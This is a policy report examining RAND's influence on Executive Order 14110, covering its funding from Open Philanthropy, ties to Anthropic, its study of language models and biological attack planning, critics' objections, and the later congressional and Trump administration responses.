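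Some RAND staff were uneasy about the direction Matheny had taken. The Daily Beast reported that people inside the organisation accused it of pushing an effective altruist agenda, after people connected with the movement took senior posts. The article does not establish how many employees held this view. Their complaint still deserves serious attention because RAND's staff knew better than outsiders which projects got money and whose advice went to officials.

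### Ties to Anthropic, OpenAI and Horizon

When Biden signed the order, Matheny was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, one of the companies the order would regulate. The trust could choose and remove part of Anthropic's board, and would in time choose a majority. Matheny's term ran until 31 December 2023, according to VentureBeat, so he probably held the seat while his researchers were advising on the order.

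The trust's members had no financial stake in Anthropic, so Matheny did not stand to make money from rules that helped it. But he had responsibilities to the company while he led an organisation that was advising the government on how to oversee it. Anthropic later said he stepped down in December 2023 to pre-empt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. By giving that reason, Anthropic conceded that the two roles could conflict, and they could already have done so in October.

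Matheny also sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy funded Horizon too. This tie relates more to government staffing than to the order's text, since a Horizon fellow might work for an official RAND was advising.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was RAND's link to OpenAI. She joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and became an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND in 2023, but she has no known connection to the executive order. She was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and she left the board later that month.

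The people behind the donations had closer ties to Anthropic than RAND did. Muehlhauser, who recommended the technology gifts of 2023, sat on Anthropic's board that spring. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and had served on OpenAI's board until 2021. Moskovitz, RAND's main private donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021 and moved his stake to a nonprofit in 2025, so in 2023 he was an investor in a company that would have to report under Section 4.2.

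Cruz was therefore right that the donor had a financial connection to an AI company. It is less clear what that connection would have led the donor to want, since an investor might welcome rules that burdened smaller competitors or oppose any rule that slowed Anthropic down. The reporting duties also applied to Anthropic. These ties gave Matheny and Open Philanthropy good reason to disclose their interests to the officials they dealt with, but it is not publicly known whether they did. The ties are not evidence that anyone designed Section 4.2 to benefit Anthropic.

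### Did the money change anyone's views?

Matheny held the views that attracted Open Philanthropy long before he received its money at RAND. His concern about engineered diseases dates to 2002, when he was working on HIV prevention in India and learned that scientists had made poliovirus in a test tube. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* recounts that colleagues of his had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now seemed only a matter of time before somebody could rebuild that virus in a basement. He began reading about the risks of biotechnology and wrote to Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon strategist who had once worked at RAND, and Marshall invited him to meet.

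He already believed in putting like-minded people into government before the gifts, so they seem to have paid for something he wanted to do anyway. In the 2017 talk to effective altruists, he described government jobs as "low-hanging fruit" that "we should be picking", according to Fox News. Six years later, he put part of Open Philanthropy's money into a programme to train people in technology policy.

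Matheny's critics agree about the continuity but see it as sinister. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that since the talk Matheny had been "very deliberate" about placing people in government and at its contractors who shared his fears about AI. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny thought a wide range of views essential and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that RAND did not approach AI as an existential threat. The official did not list any appointments that would let a reader check the accusation. If the accusation is right, though, Matheny had been pursuing his own plan since 2017, which counts against the theory that the donor bought his opinions.

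Open Philanthropy began supporting Matheny's work before he joined RAND. By December 2023 it had also given $100 million to his former centre at Georgetown, according to VentureBeat. The 2017 talk predates that centre as well, so it is still good evidence that he held his views before the funding. But by 2023 he and the funder had dealt with each other for years, and he would have known what kind of work it was likely to support.

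Funders can affect policy as much by choosing researchers who already agree with them as by changing researchers' minds. RAND's researchers disagreed about how dangerous AI was, as their 2024 panel discussion showed. The most plausible account is that the gifts gave the more worried researchers more staff, more publications and more time to talk to officials. This would have tilted the advice reaching the White House toward catastrophic risk even if every researcher wrote exactly what they believed.

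### The biological-attack study

RAND's experiment on AI and biological weapons allows a more direct test, because its result could have embarrassed the people who had warned of the danger. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest asked teams to play a hostile group planning a large biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each team had three members, who could each spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Experts then scored the plans on whether they would work, both biologically and operationally.

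The researchers published an interim report on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order. They wrote that the models had not produced explicit instructions for making a biological weapon but had given guidance that could help someone plan an attack. They had not yet compared the two groups' scores, so readers could not tell whether the models had offered anything a search engine would not.

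The final report, published in January 2024, was much more reassuring. Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. The models had given some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated information that was easy to find online. The researchers concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan such an attack, but cautioned that they had not measured how far the models were from being able to do so. The experiment used a small number of teams, so it could have missed a modest effect.

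This result was inconvenient for the people who had raised the alarm. Four months after Alstott warned the Senate in writing that existing models could already help with such attacks, RAND published evidence that these models gave no measurable help with planning one. RAND neither delayed the report nor buried the main result, though it would have had good reason to do either if it had been shaping its findings to please Open Philanthropy.

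Officials had the interim report's warning when they finished the order, but the reassuring comparison didn't appear until three months later. There is no sign that RAND arranged this timing, since Alstott had told the senators at the hearing that the work was still under way. But the interim report made the danger look better established than it was, because it described worrying answers without a comparison group.

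Later tests came closer to supporting the original warning as models improved. A few days after RAND's final report, OpenAI published an experiment with 100 participants, which found that access to GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage on biological tasks, too small to be statistically significant. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The following month, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a RAND paper that leading models could already guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They thought earlier assessments had overemphasized the hands-on skill an attacker would need.

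The 2025 paper fits the donor's concerns better than the 2024 study, but it is weak evidence that the money changed RAND's findings. Anthropic had reached a similar judgement a month earlier from tests of its own model, and that judgement worked against the company's interests because it brought stricter controls on its product. The models had also changed a great deal since Mouton and his colleagues ran their experiment in 2023.

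## What did industry, open-source advocates and AI ethics researchers object to?

Critics of Executive Order 14110 mainly objected that its reporting duties would protect large AI companies from start-ups, that it threatened open-weight models, and that worry about future catastrophe had pushed aside harms people were already suffering. Investors, trade groups and researchers raised the first two objections within a week of the signing, about six weeks before Politico reported RAND's part in the order. They directed these objections at the order or at big technology companies. Critics came to direct only the third at RAND, because of its links with effective altruism.

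### Start-ups and incumbents

On the day Biden signed the order, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, predicted that the order would harm small firms. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice's vice president, Carl Szabo, called it a "back-door regulatory scheme" that would end up "stifling new companies and competitors". A rule that costs every company the same amount is harder on small ones, which have less revenue to pay for lawyers and compliance staff.

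NetChoice defended small firms even though its members included Meta, Google and Amazon. Axios (2023) noted that those three also belonged to industry groups that welcomed the order. The president of TechNet, another trade association, said the order would strengthen American leadership in AI. Large companies therefore had lobbyists on both sides, which is evidence against the idea that they had collectively asked for these rules, though one or two of them could still have done so.

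In early November 2023, Press Herald reported that a growing group of investors, software executives and open-source advocates saw the leading companies' support for regulation as a ploy to lock in their advantage, "pulling up the ladder behind them". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities* (2023) called the order an early Christmas present for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The law journal article *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that a group of academics, investors and heads of AI start-ups published a letter to the Biden administration on 3 November. They warned that the order could stifle innovation and asked to discuss rules that would leave room for open-source AI.

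The most persistent critics worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning policy bent to serve a special interest. He also thought the compute threshold was too difficult to enforce. In July 2024 his partner Marc Andreessen warned of "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and wondered whether officials were creating it out of ignorance or malice. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), which reported the remark, wrongly described the order as regulating who could operate supercomputers. Section 4.2 let anyone run a cluster of any size, provided they told the government about the largest ones.

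Horowitz blamed his own side for how the order came out. "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round," he told Axios. Open-source supporters told Axios that Altman, who had met dozens of lawmakers, and other supporters of closed models had played an outsized part in that conversation. The article does not mention RAND, although Axios published it seven weeks after the Politico story.

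### Who had to report, and what it took

The order's reporting duties applied to very few companies in 2023. Heim and Koessler estimated that reaching the threshold cost about $70 million in computing, so even a company only planning such a model needed that much money. Most start-ups built products on somebody else's model and had nothing to report under this part of the order.

The Commerce Department began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning a dual-use foundation model. Its proposal for permanent quarterly reports, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required a company to report only what had changed since its last filing. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to confirm seven times, over 21 months, that it had nothing new to add before it could stop filing. This is tedious but cheap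 compared with training the model. Hiring two people at $250,000 a year each to do nothing else would cost less than 1 percent of the $70 million computing bill.

Some critics still had concerns despite the low cost. On the day of the signing, Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, told Axios that both companies and regulators would have to "navigate uncharted waters" because methods for red-teaming and for detecting AI content still needed research. A year later, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the proposal's reliance on compute thresholds. Such uncertainty is harder on small companies, but they would have had to spend very large sums before facing it.

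The order's rules for cloud companies attracted less attention but gave more reason to worry about smaller businesses. American providers of any size would have had to make sure their foreign resellers kept records of each foreign customer's name, address, payment source, telephone number and internet addresses. This could have been expensive for a regional cloud provider with a few resellers abroad, while Amazon or Microsoft would hardly have noticed the cost. The order did let the Commerce Department exempt providers whose resellers followed good security practice.

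The cost of training models kept start-ups out of the market more than reporting requirements did. In June 2023, Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, testified to the House science committee alongside RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Farshchi said that the most advanced generative models cost more than $100 million to train, and that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on the investor's computing services. In testimony recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed a public computing resource for researchers and small firms, and the order later launched a pilot of one.

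### Did Anthropic and OpenAI gain anything?

There is no public evidence that the order made a competitor of Anthropic or OpenAI cancel a model, delay a release or lose an investor, which would be signs of a measurable advantage for the two companies. Section 4.2 instead gave both companies duties that most of their smaller rivals escaped. The law let them keep their reports confidential, so they could not easily present them as official approval.

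Developers may have gained in ways that are harder to measure. The Commerce Department said it would use their reports partly to work out which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence. A developer that reported good security might have found it easier to sell to the military. The department never finalised the rule, so any advantage had little time to develop.

In April 2024, officials named the 22 members of the order's advisory board on critical infrastructure. Two people at Andreessen Horowitz then complained in The Wall Street Journal that none of the members represented a start-up. The AI companies on the board were either among the world's largest or had taken large sums from companies that were. The criticism is fair because, although the board could only advise, its members had regular contact with officials that start-ups lacked.

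The more serious worry was that licensing might come next. Altman had called for it, and a company that already has safety staff and lawyers can get a licence more easily than a newcomer can. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who research AI and its policy, were more sympathetic, but they wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the reports could be a stepping stone to licensing or liability. They also thought that if reporting proved burdensome, some developers would deliberately keep their models just below the threshold, leaving only the richest companies to build anything larger. Biden's officials later tied a licence to 10^26 operations only once, in the export rule of January 2025, and that rule burdened closed models, the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI make.

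Critics aimed the incumbent-advantage argument at the order and the companies. Extending it to RAND takes more evidence, some of which exists. Matheny sat on the trust that helped to oversee Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in the company. Matheny also told the House committee that many AI firms were calling for government oversight because "It's good for their business." He was talking about consumer trust, and compared AI to early aviation and medicines, where government testing had made American products safer and so easier to sell. But a start-up founder could reasonably take the remark as an admission that regulation favors established companies.

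The charge of protecting incumbents applies better to what RAND staff recommended than to what Biden signed. Matheny suggested reports from anyone with more than 1,000 AI chips, which would have reached many companies far smaller than OpenAI, and he supported licensing. Jeff Alstott wanted independent assessors with the power to hold models back. The final order was narrower, and officials had removed most of the burden that these proposals would have placed on Anthropic's small competitors.

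### Why stolen weights worried open-source developers

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. It loses that control once someone else has a copy of the weights. Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that an attacker who got the weights would have "the entire neural network". The attacker could then train away the safeguards and run the model in private.

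The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. If a stolen copy of a model's weights would threaten national security, it is hard to explain why a published copy would not. Section 4.2 required developers above the threshold to report who possessed their models' weights and how they were protected. An open developer would have had to answer that anyone might possess the weights and that nobody was protecting them. The order did not forbid this, but open-source advocates could foresee officials concluding that it should be forbidden.

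Their fear had some basis in what officials were saying. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (March 2024), a coalition letter, cites an October 2023 *Atlantic* report that the Commerce Department was considering a blockade on a broad category of AI programs. It also quotes Alan Estevez, the department's under secretary responsible for export controls, who said in December 2023 that a team was working on what to do about large language models.

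Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known opponents, signed a letter to Biden arguing that the order would leave AI in the hands of a few wealthy companies, as Borella (2023) reported on 5 November. Meta released the weights of its own leading models, so it had a commercial interest in the question as well as a principled one.

In *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, accused companies that would rather not compete with free models, and also "some nonprofits and individuals", of exaggerating the risks. RAND is a nonprofit, but Ng named no organisation. His account of opinion in Washington also suggests influences other than RAND's donor. He wrote that senior American officials tended to roll their eyes at the idea of human extinction and worried about disinformation instead, and that the pressure against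 open source came from people who feared that rival countries would use it.

One of Ng's objections to the order itself, as summarised by Data Science Central, was its use of the Defense Production Act. He thought using a law usually kept for wars and emergencies made officials see an everyday technology as a security matter. Electricity and encryption also have military uses, and he considered it a mistake to treat the safety of consumer products and weapons as one problem.

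### Regulating models or regulating uses

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, testified alongside Matheny at the June 2023 hearing. He told the committee that his company's website, where developers share AI models, held more than 200,000 open models, including 5,000 added in the previous week. Many were small and specialised, such as tools that read lips for people with hearing disabilities or translate languages with few written sources. He argued that open science had produced most of the field's progress, including the design behind today's language models, and that openness let universities, charities and policymakers check what large companies were doing.

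The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked Delangue how Congress could avoid rules that stifle innovation. Delangue answered that rules should focus on the riskiest uses and sectors. He compared AI to software, where he thought regulation should target final uses in specific fields rather than software in general. Ng and LeCun take the same view. Ng gives the example of a medical device, which he says should meet medical standards whatever model runs inside it.

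Lucas had asked Matheny to compare rules for particular uses of AI with broad limits on its development. Matheny replied that with the largest models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases". He wanted testing before training and before release, and suggested that the government require it in contracts with cloud companies. He also recommended research on controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without safeguards, and such controls could have stopped an open-weight project before it began.

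Each man was right about a different kind of danger. Rules about uses work well against a landlord's screening software, because regulators can find the landlord, but they do little against somebody who downloads a model to plan a crime. Rules about models can hinder that person indirectly, but they also restrict everybody who wanted the lip-reading tool. To avoid this dilemma, Narayanan and colleagues proposed protecting the targets of an attack. Someone planning to release a pathogen has to obtain its DNA, and a supplier can check who is ordering it, whichever model the buyer used. They counted the order's provisions on DNA screening and on finding software flaws as examples of this approach, and praised the order for using it so consistently.

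Martin Casado, another partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made a different safety argument in testimony to a Senate forum on 6 December. Casado (2023), in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, argued that open models are safer because thousands of people search them for flaws. This argument is sound for ordinary code, which a programmer can read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Casado was wrong to say that recent advances had solved this problem, although outsiders can still learn a great deal by testing a model they have downloaded. Casado did not mention RAND or the order.

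RAND is more closely connected to this dispute than to the first. Matheny had publicly opposed letting developers freely share models above a certain size, and he, Alstott and Nevo wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights from theft. Delangue, LeCun and Ng would have had good reason to oppose those ideas by name, but their arguments were about the policy, and Delangue made his four months before the order.

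### Section 4.6 and the report on open weights

Biden's order did not restrict the release of any model. Section 4.6 told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of dual-use models with widely available weights, and on suitable policies for them. The consultation was to cover regulation, so it could lead to restrictions. Narayanan and colleagues, who opposed licensing, called the order good news on balance for supporters of openness. Every open model then in existence fell well below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, so their developers had nothing to report.

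The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA detailed the case against open weights in its request for comment. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, was getting cheaper, so more people could adapt a model to do harm. An attacker could also study an open model to find weaknesses in closed models trained on similar data. And nobody could monitor what users did with a copy, which might make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent.

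NTIA (2024) received more than 300 comments. The coalition behind the March letter, whose contacts worked at Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked officials to listen to agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science, "not just the agencies that oversee national security" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter*). This was the closest the open-source campaign came to complaining about whose advice counted, but it concerned government departments, not think tanks.

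The Commerce Department's report, published on 30 July 2024, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Officials would gather evidence on the risks and could reconsider limits if it became strong enough. Open-source advocates, who had feared that the consultation was the first step toward a ban, can take some credit for this advice, since hearing from hundreds of opponents gives an agency reason to be careful. But the advice also counts against the theory that people hostile to open models had captured the process, because if RAND staff did press for limits on open weights, they did not get them.

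Andreessen Horowitz's two writers even cited RAND in their *Wall Street Journal* article, saying that studies from Stanford and RAND had found open models no riskier than closed ones. They did not identify the RAND study. They most likely meant RAND's experiment on planning biological attacks, which compared language models with the internet alone, not open models with closed ones. Still, their use of RAND as support suggests that they did not believe it had engineered an attack on open source.

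The alliances have shifted since then. In July 2026, about 25 companies signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a public letter defending open models. Fortune (2026) lists Hugging Face, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz among the signatories. It also lists Microsoft, which the investors had accused two years earlier of using safety to suppress open competitors. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign and published its own position.

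Ng has also accepted a form of government review. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to voluntarily let officials examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng called this "a reasonable compromise", because the new models' ability to find software flaws posed a legitimate risk. NetChoice doubted that the arrangement would stay voluntary under a later president. Biden's order had required companies to send reports but not the models themselves, and it rested partly on dangers that Ng thought imaginary.

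### Bias, surveillance and other present harms

VentureBeat's reporter connected the third objection to RAND. After reading the Politico article, the reporter described a network of effective altruists in AI security, including Matheny, Alstott and Nevo. The reporter wrote that critics of the movement thought its concern with existential risk came at the expense of measurable problems such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. The reporter did not name these critics or identify anything in the order that had suffered as a result.

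Groups that campaign on those problems mostly welcomed the order. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), Nicole Gill, who runs the group, praised the order's "efforts to prevent algorithmic discrimination". The Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, led a letter thanking Vice President Kamala Harris for taking on discriminatory algorithms and harmful facial recognition. The letter contrasted this with "industry-led talking points", which it said hid what people were already experiencing. Advocates often praise a president in public to encourage further action, so these statements may be a little more favorable than the groups' private views. But campaigners who thought the focus on catastrophic risks had displaced their cause would have had little reason to praise the order for addressing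 it.

The order's text supports them. Its first paragraph, in the Federal Register, lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and stifled competition before national security. Biden also committed his administration to holding developers and users of AI to standards against unlawful discrimination, "including in the justice system" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Axios reported that Representative Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill about automated decisions, had helped lay the groundwork for the civil rights language. Besides the measures on tenant screening, sentencing and the monitoring of workers, the order required agencies to report on how AI might affect the labour market and study ways to support people who lost their jobs, according to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*. Narayanan and colleagues noticed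 that the order never mentioned existential risk or artificial general intelligence.

The objection is more convincing when limited to the order's requirements for private companies. The order covered present harms at length, but the strictest of these requirements addressed other risks. Developers of very large models had to tell the government what their tests had found about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but no company had to report whether its model discriminated against job applicants. The order's interim list of reportable tests also left out the societal risks, such as bias, that were in the companies' July commitments. Narayanan and colleagues saw a "glaring absence" of transparency rules, such as requirements to disclose training data, the work of the people who label it, or a model's effects once in use.

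The order treated surveillance the same way, requiring the Attorney General to study how police used AI but not forbidding any police force to use a particular tool. One critic, quoted by Progressive Hub on the day the order was signed, warned that the administration's effort would fail without "real limits on how law enforcement uses AI". The order was firmer about federal agencies' own use of AI, requiring minimum safeguards.

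The law may account for much of this difference. Biden could demand reports from companies under the Defense Production Act because he tied the reports to national defence, and biological weapons fit that purpose far more easily than biased hiring software. He could give orders to federal agencies directly. A president who cared equally about both kinds of harm might still have produced a lopsided order, because Congress had given him more power to address one of them.

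Advocates for people harmed by today's systems also shared some aims with RAND. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on AI ethics at Twitter, testified at the same June 2023 hearing as Matheny. She asked for independent researchers to have access to companies' models, and for legal protection for outsiders who look for flaws. Alstott later asked for independent assessors. Chowdhury's audits would have looked for bias as well as for weapons, but both proposals would have had outsiders do the testing instead of the companies. Section 4.2 of the order provided for none of this and left companies to describe their own tests in confidence.

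Casado, who had no ties to civil rights groups in this debate, shared Chowdhury's complaint about priorities. He also told the senators that fear of doomsday diverted attention from "real and immediate challenges", by which he meant cybersecurity and consumer data. But he concluded that the government should regulate less, whereas Chowdhury had told the House that good governance helps innovation.

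To show that RAND helped shift the order's focus away from present harms, a critic would need evidence that its staff persuaded officials to drop or weaken something. The best place to look is the order's list of tests, which omits societal risks such as bias, because RAND staff reportedly worked on that part and Alstott's testimony concentrated on weapons. An early draft that included bias, with a RAND comment arguing against it, would be strong evidence. Without such a draft, the omission could equally have come from a government lawyer checking what the Defense Production Act allowed.

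## What did Congress and the Trump administration do about RAND's role?

Ted Cruz is the only member of Congress known to have asked RAND to explain its role in Executive Order 14110, and no answer from RAND is public. The House science committee mentioned RAND only in a footnote to a letter about research grants. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 without publishing any findings about who had drafted it. His AI adviser later attacked RAND's main private donor. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that revived some government review of advanced models but made it voluntary.

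### The House letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST. Biden's order had given NIST much of the work on testing AI models, and a new AI Safety Institute inside the agency was going to pay outside groups for research. The lawmakers, led by Frank Lucas, the chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, asked for a briefing on how the institute would award the money. They wrote that findings in AI safety "are often self-referential" and have not been improved in response to expert criticism. They also warned that good tests for AI could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush (Office of Rep. Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023).

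The letter mentions RAND only in a footnote, as an example of research published without academic peer review. That is a fair description of RAND's own reports, which RAND reviews itself, but it has nothing to do with the executive order. The members are also unlikely to have been reacting to Politico's story, because they sent their letter at least a day before the story was published.

Neither Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* nor the signatories' own press release about the letter mentioned RAND. By 27 December, however, the Politico story was well known, and DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a warning about RAND. The footnote slightly supports that reading, but the headline presented one example as the letter's subject.

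A NIST spokesperson said the agency would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to AIPressRoom. On 19 December NIST asked the public for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. The letter may have been part of the reason, but NIST needed the advice anyway because Biden had given it until July 2024 to write red-teaming guidelines. No award from the institute to RAND is publicly known.

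### Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz's scrutiny of RAND grew out of a wider inquiry into who was paying the government's AI staff. In mid-2024 he wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported his argument that agencies could have finished the order's many tasks only by borrowing "temporary—but influential" staff. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding* (2024) adds that agencies do not have to report these staff loans to the government's personnel office. This is a real gap in oversight, whether or not Cruz's suspicions are justified, although Axios noted that government watchdogs had praised the programme.

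His letter to Matheny followed on 13 September. Cruz alleged that RAND had played an "outsized role" in drafting the order, that it had ties to AI companies the order would protect, and that it had earlier helped the Biden administration to censor Americans online. The Senate Commerce Committee's copy of the letter and the Benton Institute's summary together give five requests, which RAND had two weeks to answer:

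- explain in detail its role in drafting the order;
- name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised officials about it, everyone it had hired from the federal government since the signing, and everyone whom another organisation had paid for work at RAND since January 2021;
- list its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation since January 2021;
- list its meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023;
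- hand over all documents and research it had given the federal government since January 2021.

Full answers to the first two requests and a list of the meetings would have settled much of what is still in doubt. Cruz chose a good date range for the list of meetings, from three weeks before Matheny's testimony to the House until two days after Biden signed the order. The last request was far too broad, because RAND works mostly for federal agencies and could not have collected nearly four years of that work in two weeks. Cruz also never asked separately for the "substantial" written drafts, the documents that mattered most to his accusation.

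### The censorship complaint

Much of the letter concerns social media. Cruz cited two contracts that the Department of Homeland Security had given RAND for research on misinformation. The first, from September 2021, was for helping the department work out which of its missions false information could harm. The second, from June 2022, was for drawing up an agenda for further research. Cruz also cited a 2023 report from RAND's homeland security division, which he accused of wanting the government to spy on people in virtual worlds to track false claims.

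These documents are evidence that RAND studied misinformation for the government, but not that it censored anyone. Cruz cited no post that RAND had removed or asked a company to remove. Instead, he said watchdog groups were worried that "awards like these" had led to censorship, and cited a Fox News report on claims by one such group, the Media Research Center.

Cruz could connect this complaint with the executive order only by assuming that safety testing would let officials decide what AI models could say. The list of tests in Section 4.2 gives that assumption little support, because it left out societal risks. Cruz had a better example in an April 2024 RAND paper by Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, which suggested that the government could set basic requirements for how AI platforms moderate content. But they wrote it six months after Biden signed the order, and it was a published proposal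 that anyone could dispute.

Cruz was also writing less than eight weeks before a presidential election. He called Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, the "AI Czar" throughout, and told Matheny that leaders of the organisations he was criticising were funding her campaign. His questions about the drafting are still reasonable, but the election helps to explain why he raised so much else alongside them. Some of his checking was careless. He cited an announcement from September 2023 for his claim that Matheny was still a trustee at Anthropic, which was apparently more than eight months out of date.

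### What came of the inquiry

RAND's reply to Cruz, if it sent one, is not public. Cruz could do little to force a reply in 2024 because Democrats controlled the Senate and he could not issue a subpoena alone.

Cruz became chairman of the committee in January 2025, which gave him much more power to demand documents. No report or hearing on RAND's part in the order is known to have followed. In April 2026, a Washington Examiner reporter revisited his 2024 letters to federal agencies and described his allegations but no findings. Cruz's office did not respond to a request for comment. By then Biden's order was no longer in force, and Cruz may have lost interest in who had written it.

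Cruz had already widened his complaint in late 2024, before taking over the Senate Commerce Committee, when he asked the Justice Department for information on foreign bodies engaged in political activity to affect American AI policy. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) records his objections to the Biden administration's work with Britain and the European Union, including an April agreement with Britain on how to evaluate AI models.

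### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting duties. RAND's involvement was probably not the reason. The Republican platform promised to repeal the order in July 2024, two months before Cruz wrote to Matheny, saying it hindered innovation. Trump has continued to give that explanation, and in his 2026 AI order he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden placed on developers.

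In the paper that Cruz criticised, Helmus and Chandra warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress consider more permanent laws. Cruz quoted the warning as a sign that RAND was shifting its research to support Biden's policy, but it also accurately described how weak an executive order is as a legal instrument.

RAND does not seem to have suffered much. Its income from contracts and grants held steady in the financial year that ended in September 2025, and the federal share of that income rose, although the administration could have tried to punish RAND by cutting its federal funding.

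### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the wider argument about donors in November 2025. In a post on X, he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributed the money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest.

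Sacks's evidence that this money had changed public opinion was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ so much in politics, economics and media that this gap cannot by itself show what one group of American donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the dangers the donors discuss.

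Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that the organisation saw enormous potential in AI and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on its risks. The spokesperson said leaders of both parties also considered some of those risks unprecedented. This answers the charge that the funder is hostile to technology, but not the more difficult complaint that one donor pays for a large part of the expert advice on a subject.

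Roytburg's account of the dispute mentions neither RAND nor the 2023 order. RAND would have been a better example for Sacks than the poll, because in RAND's case the donor's money supported people who advised the White House, although the known gifts to RAND come to less than 6 percent of $1 billion.

### The documents on Buchanan's hiring

The Washington Examiner's April 2026 documents concern Matheny's earlier recruitment of Ben Buchanan, who later became the White House special adviser on AI. They contain nothing about the drafting of the 2023 order.

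Matheny brought Buchanan in under the same personnel law that Cruz had questioned. Open Philanthropy had given Buchanan's research centre at Georgetown University $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in government, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, which weakens the suspicion that a donor was paying for White House staff.

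The Examiner's reporter saw a possible conflict of interest in Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged Trump to keep such limits. But Buchanan had argued in print in 2020, before that funding round, that computing power was strategically important, so the idea did not come from the company. The reporter also conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that Trump's administration had used the same law to hire AI experts, and that he had complied with all the ethics rules.

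### Trump's order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Most of the order is about defending computer systems. For example, it directs agencies to strengthen their networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate the repair of software flaws. Section 3 asks AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models early.

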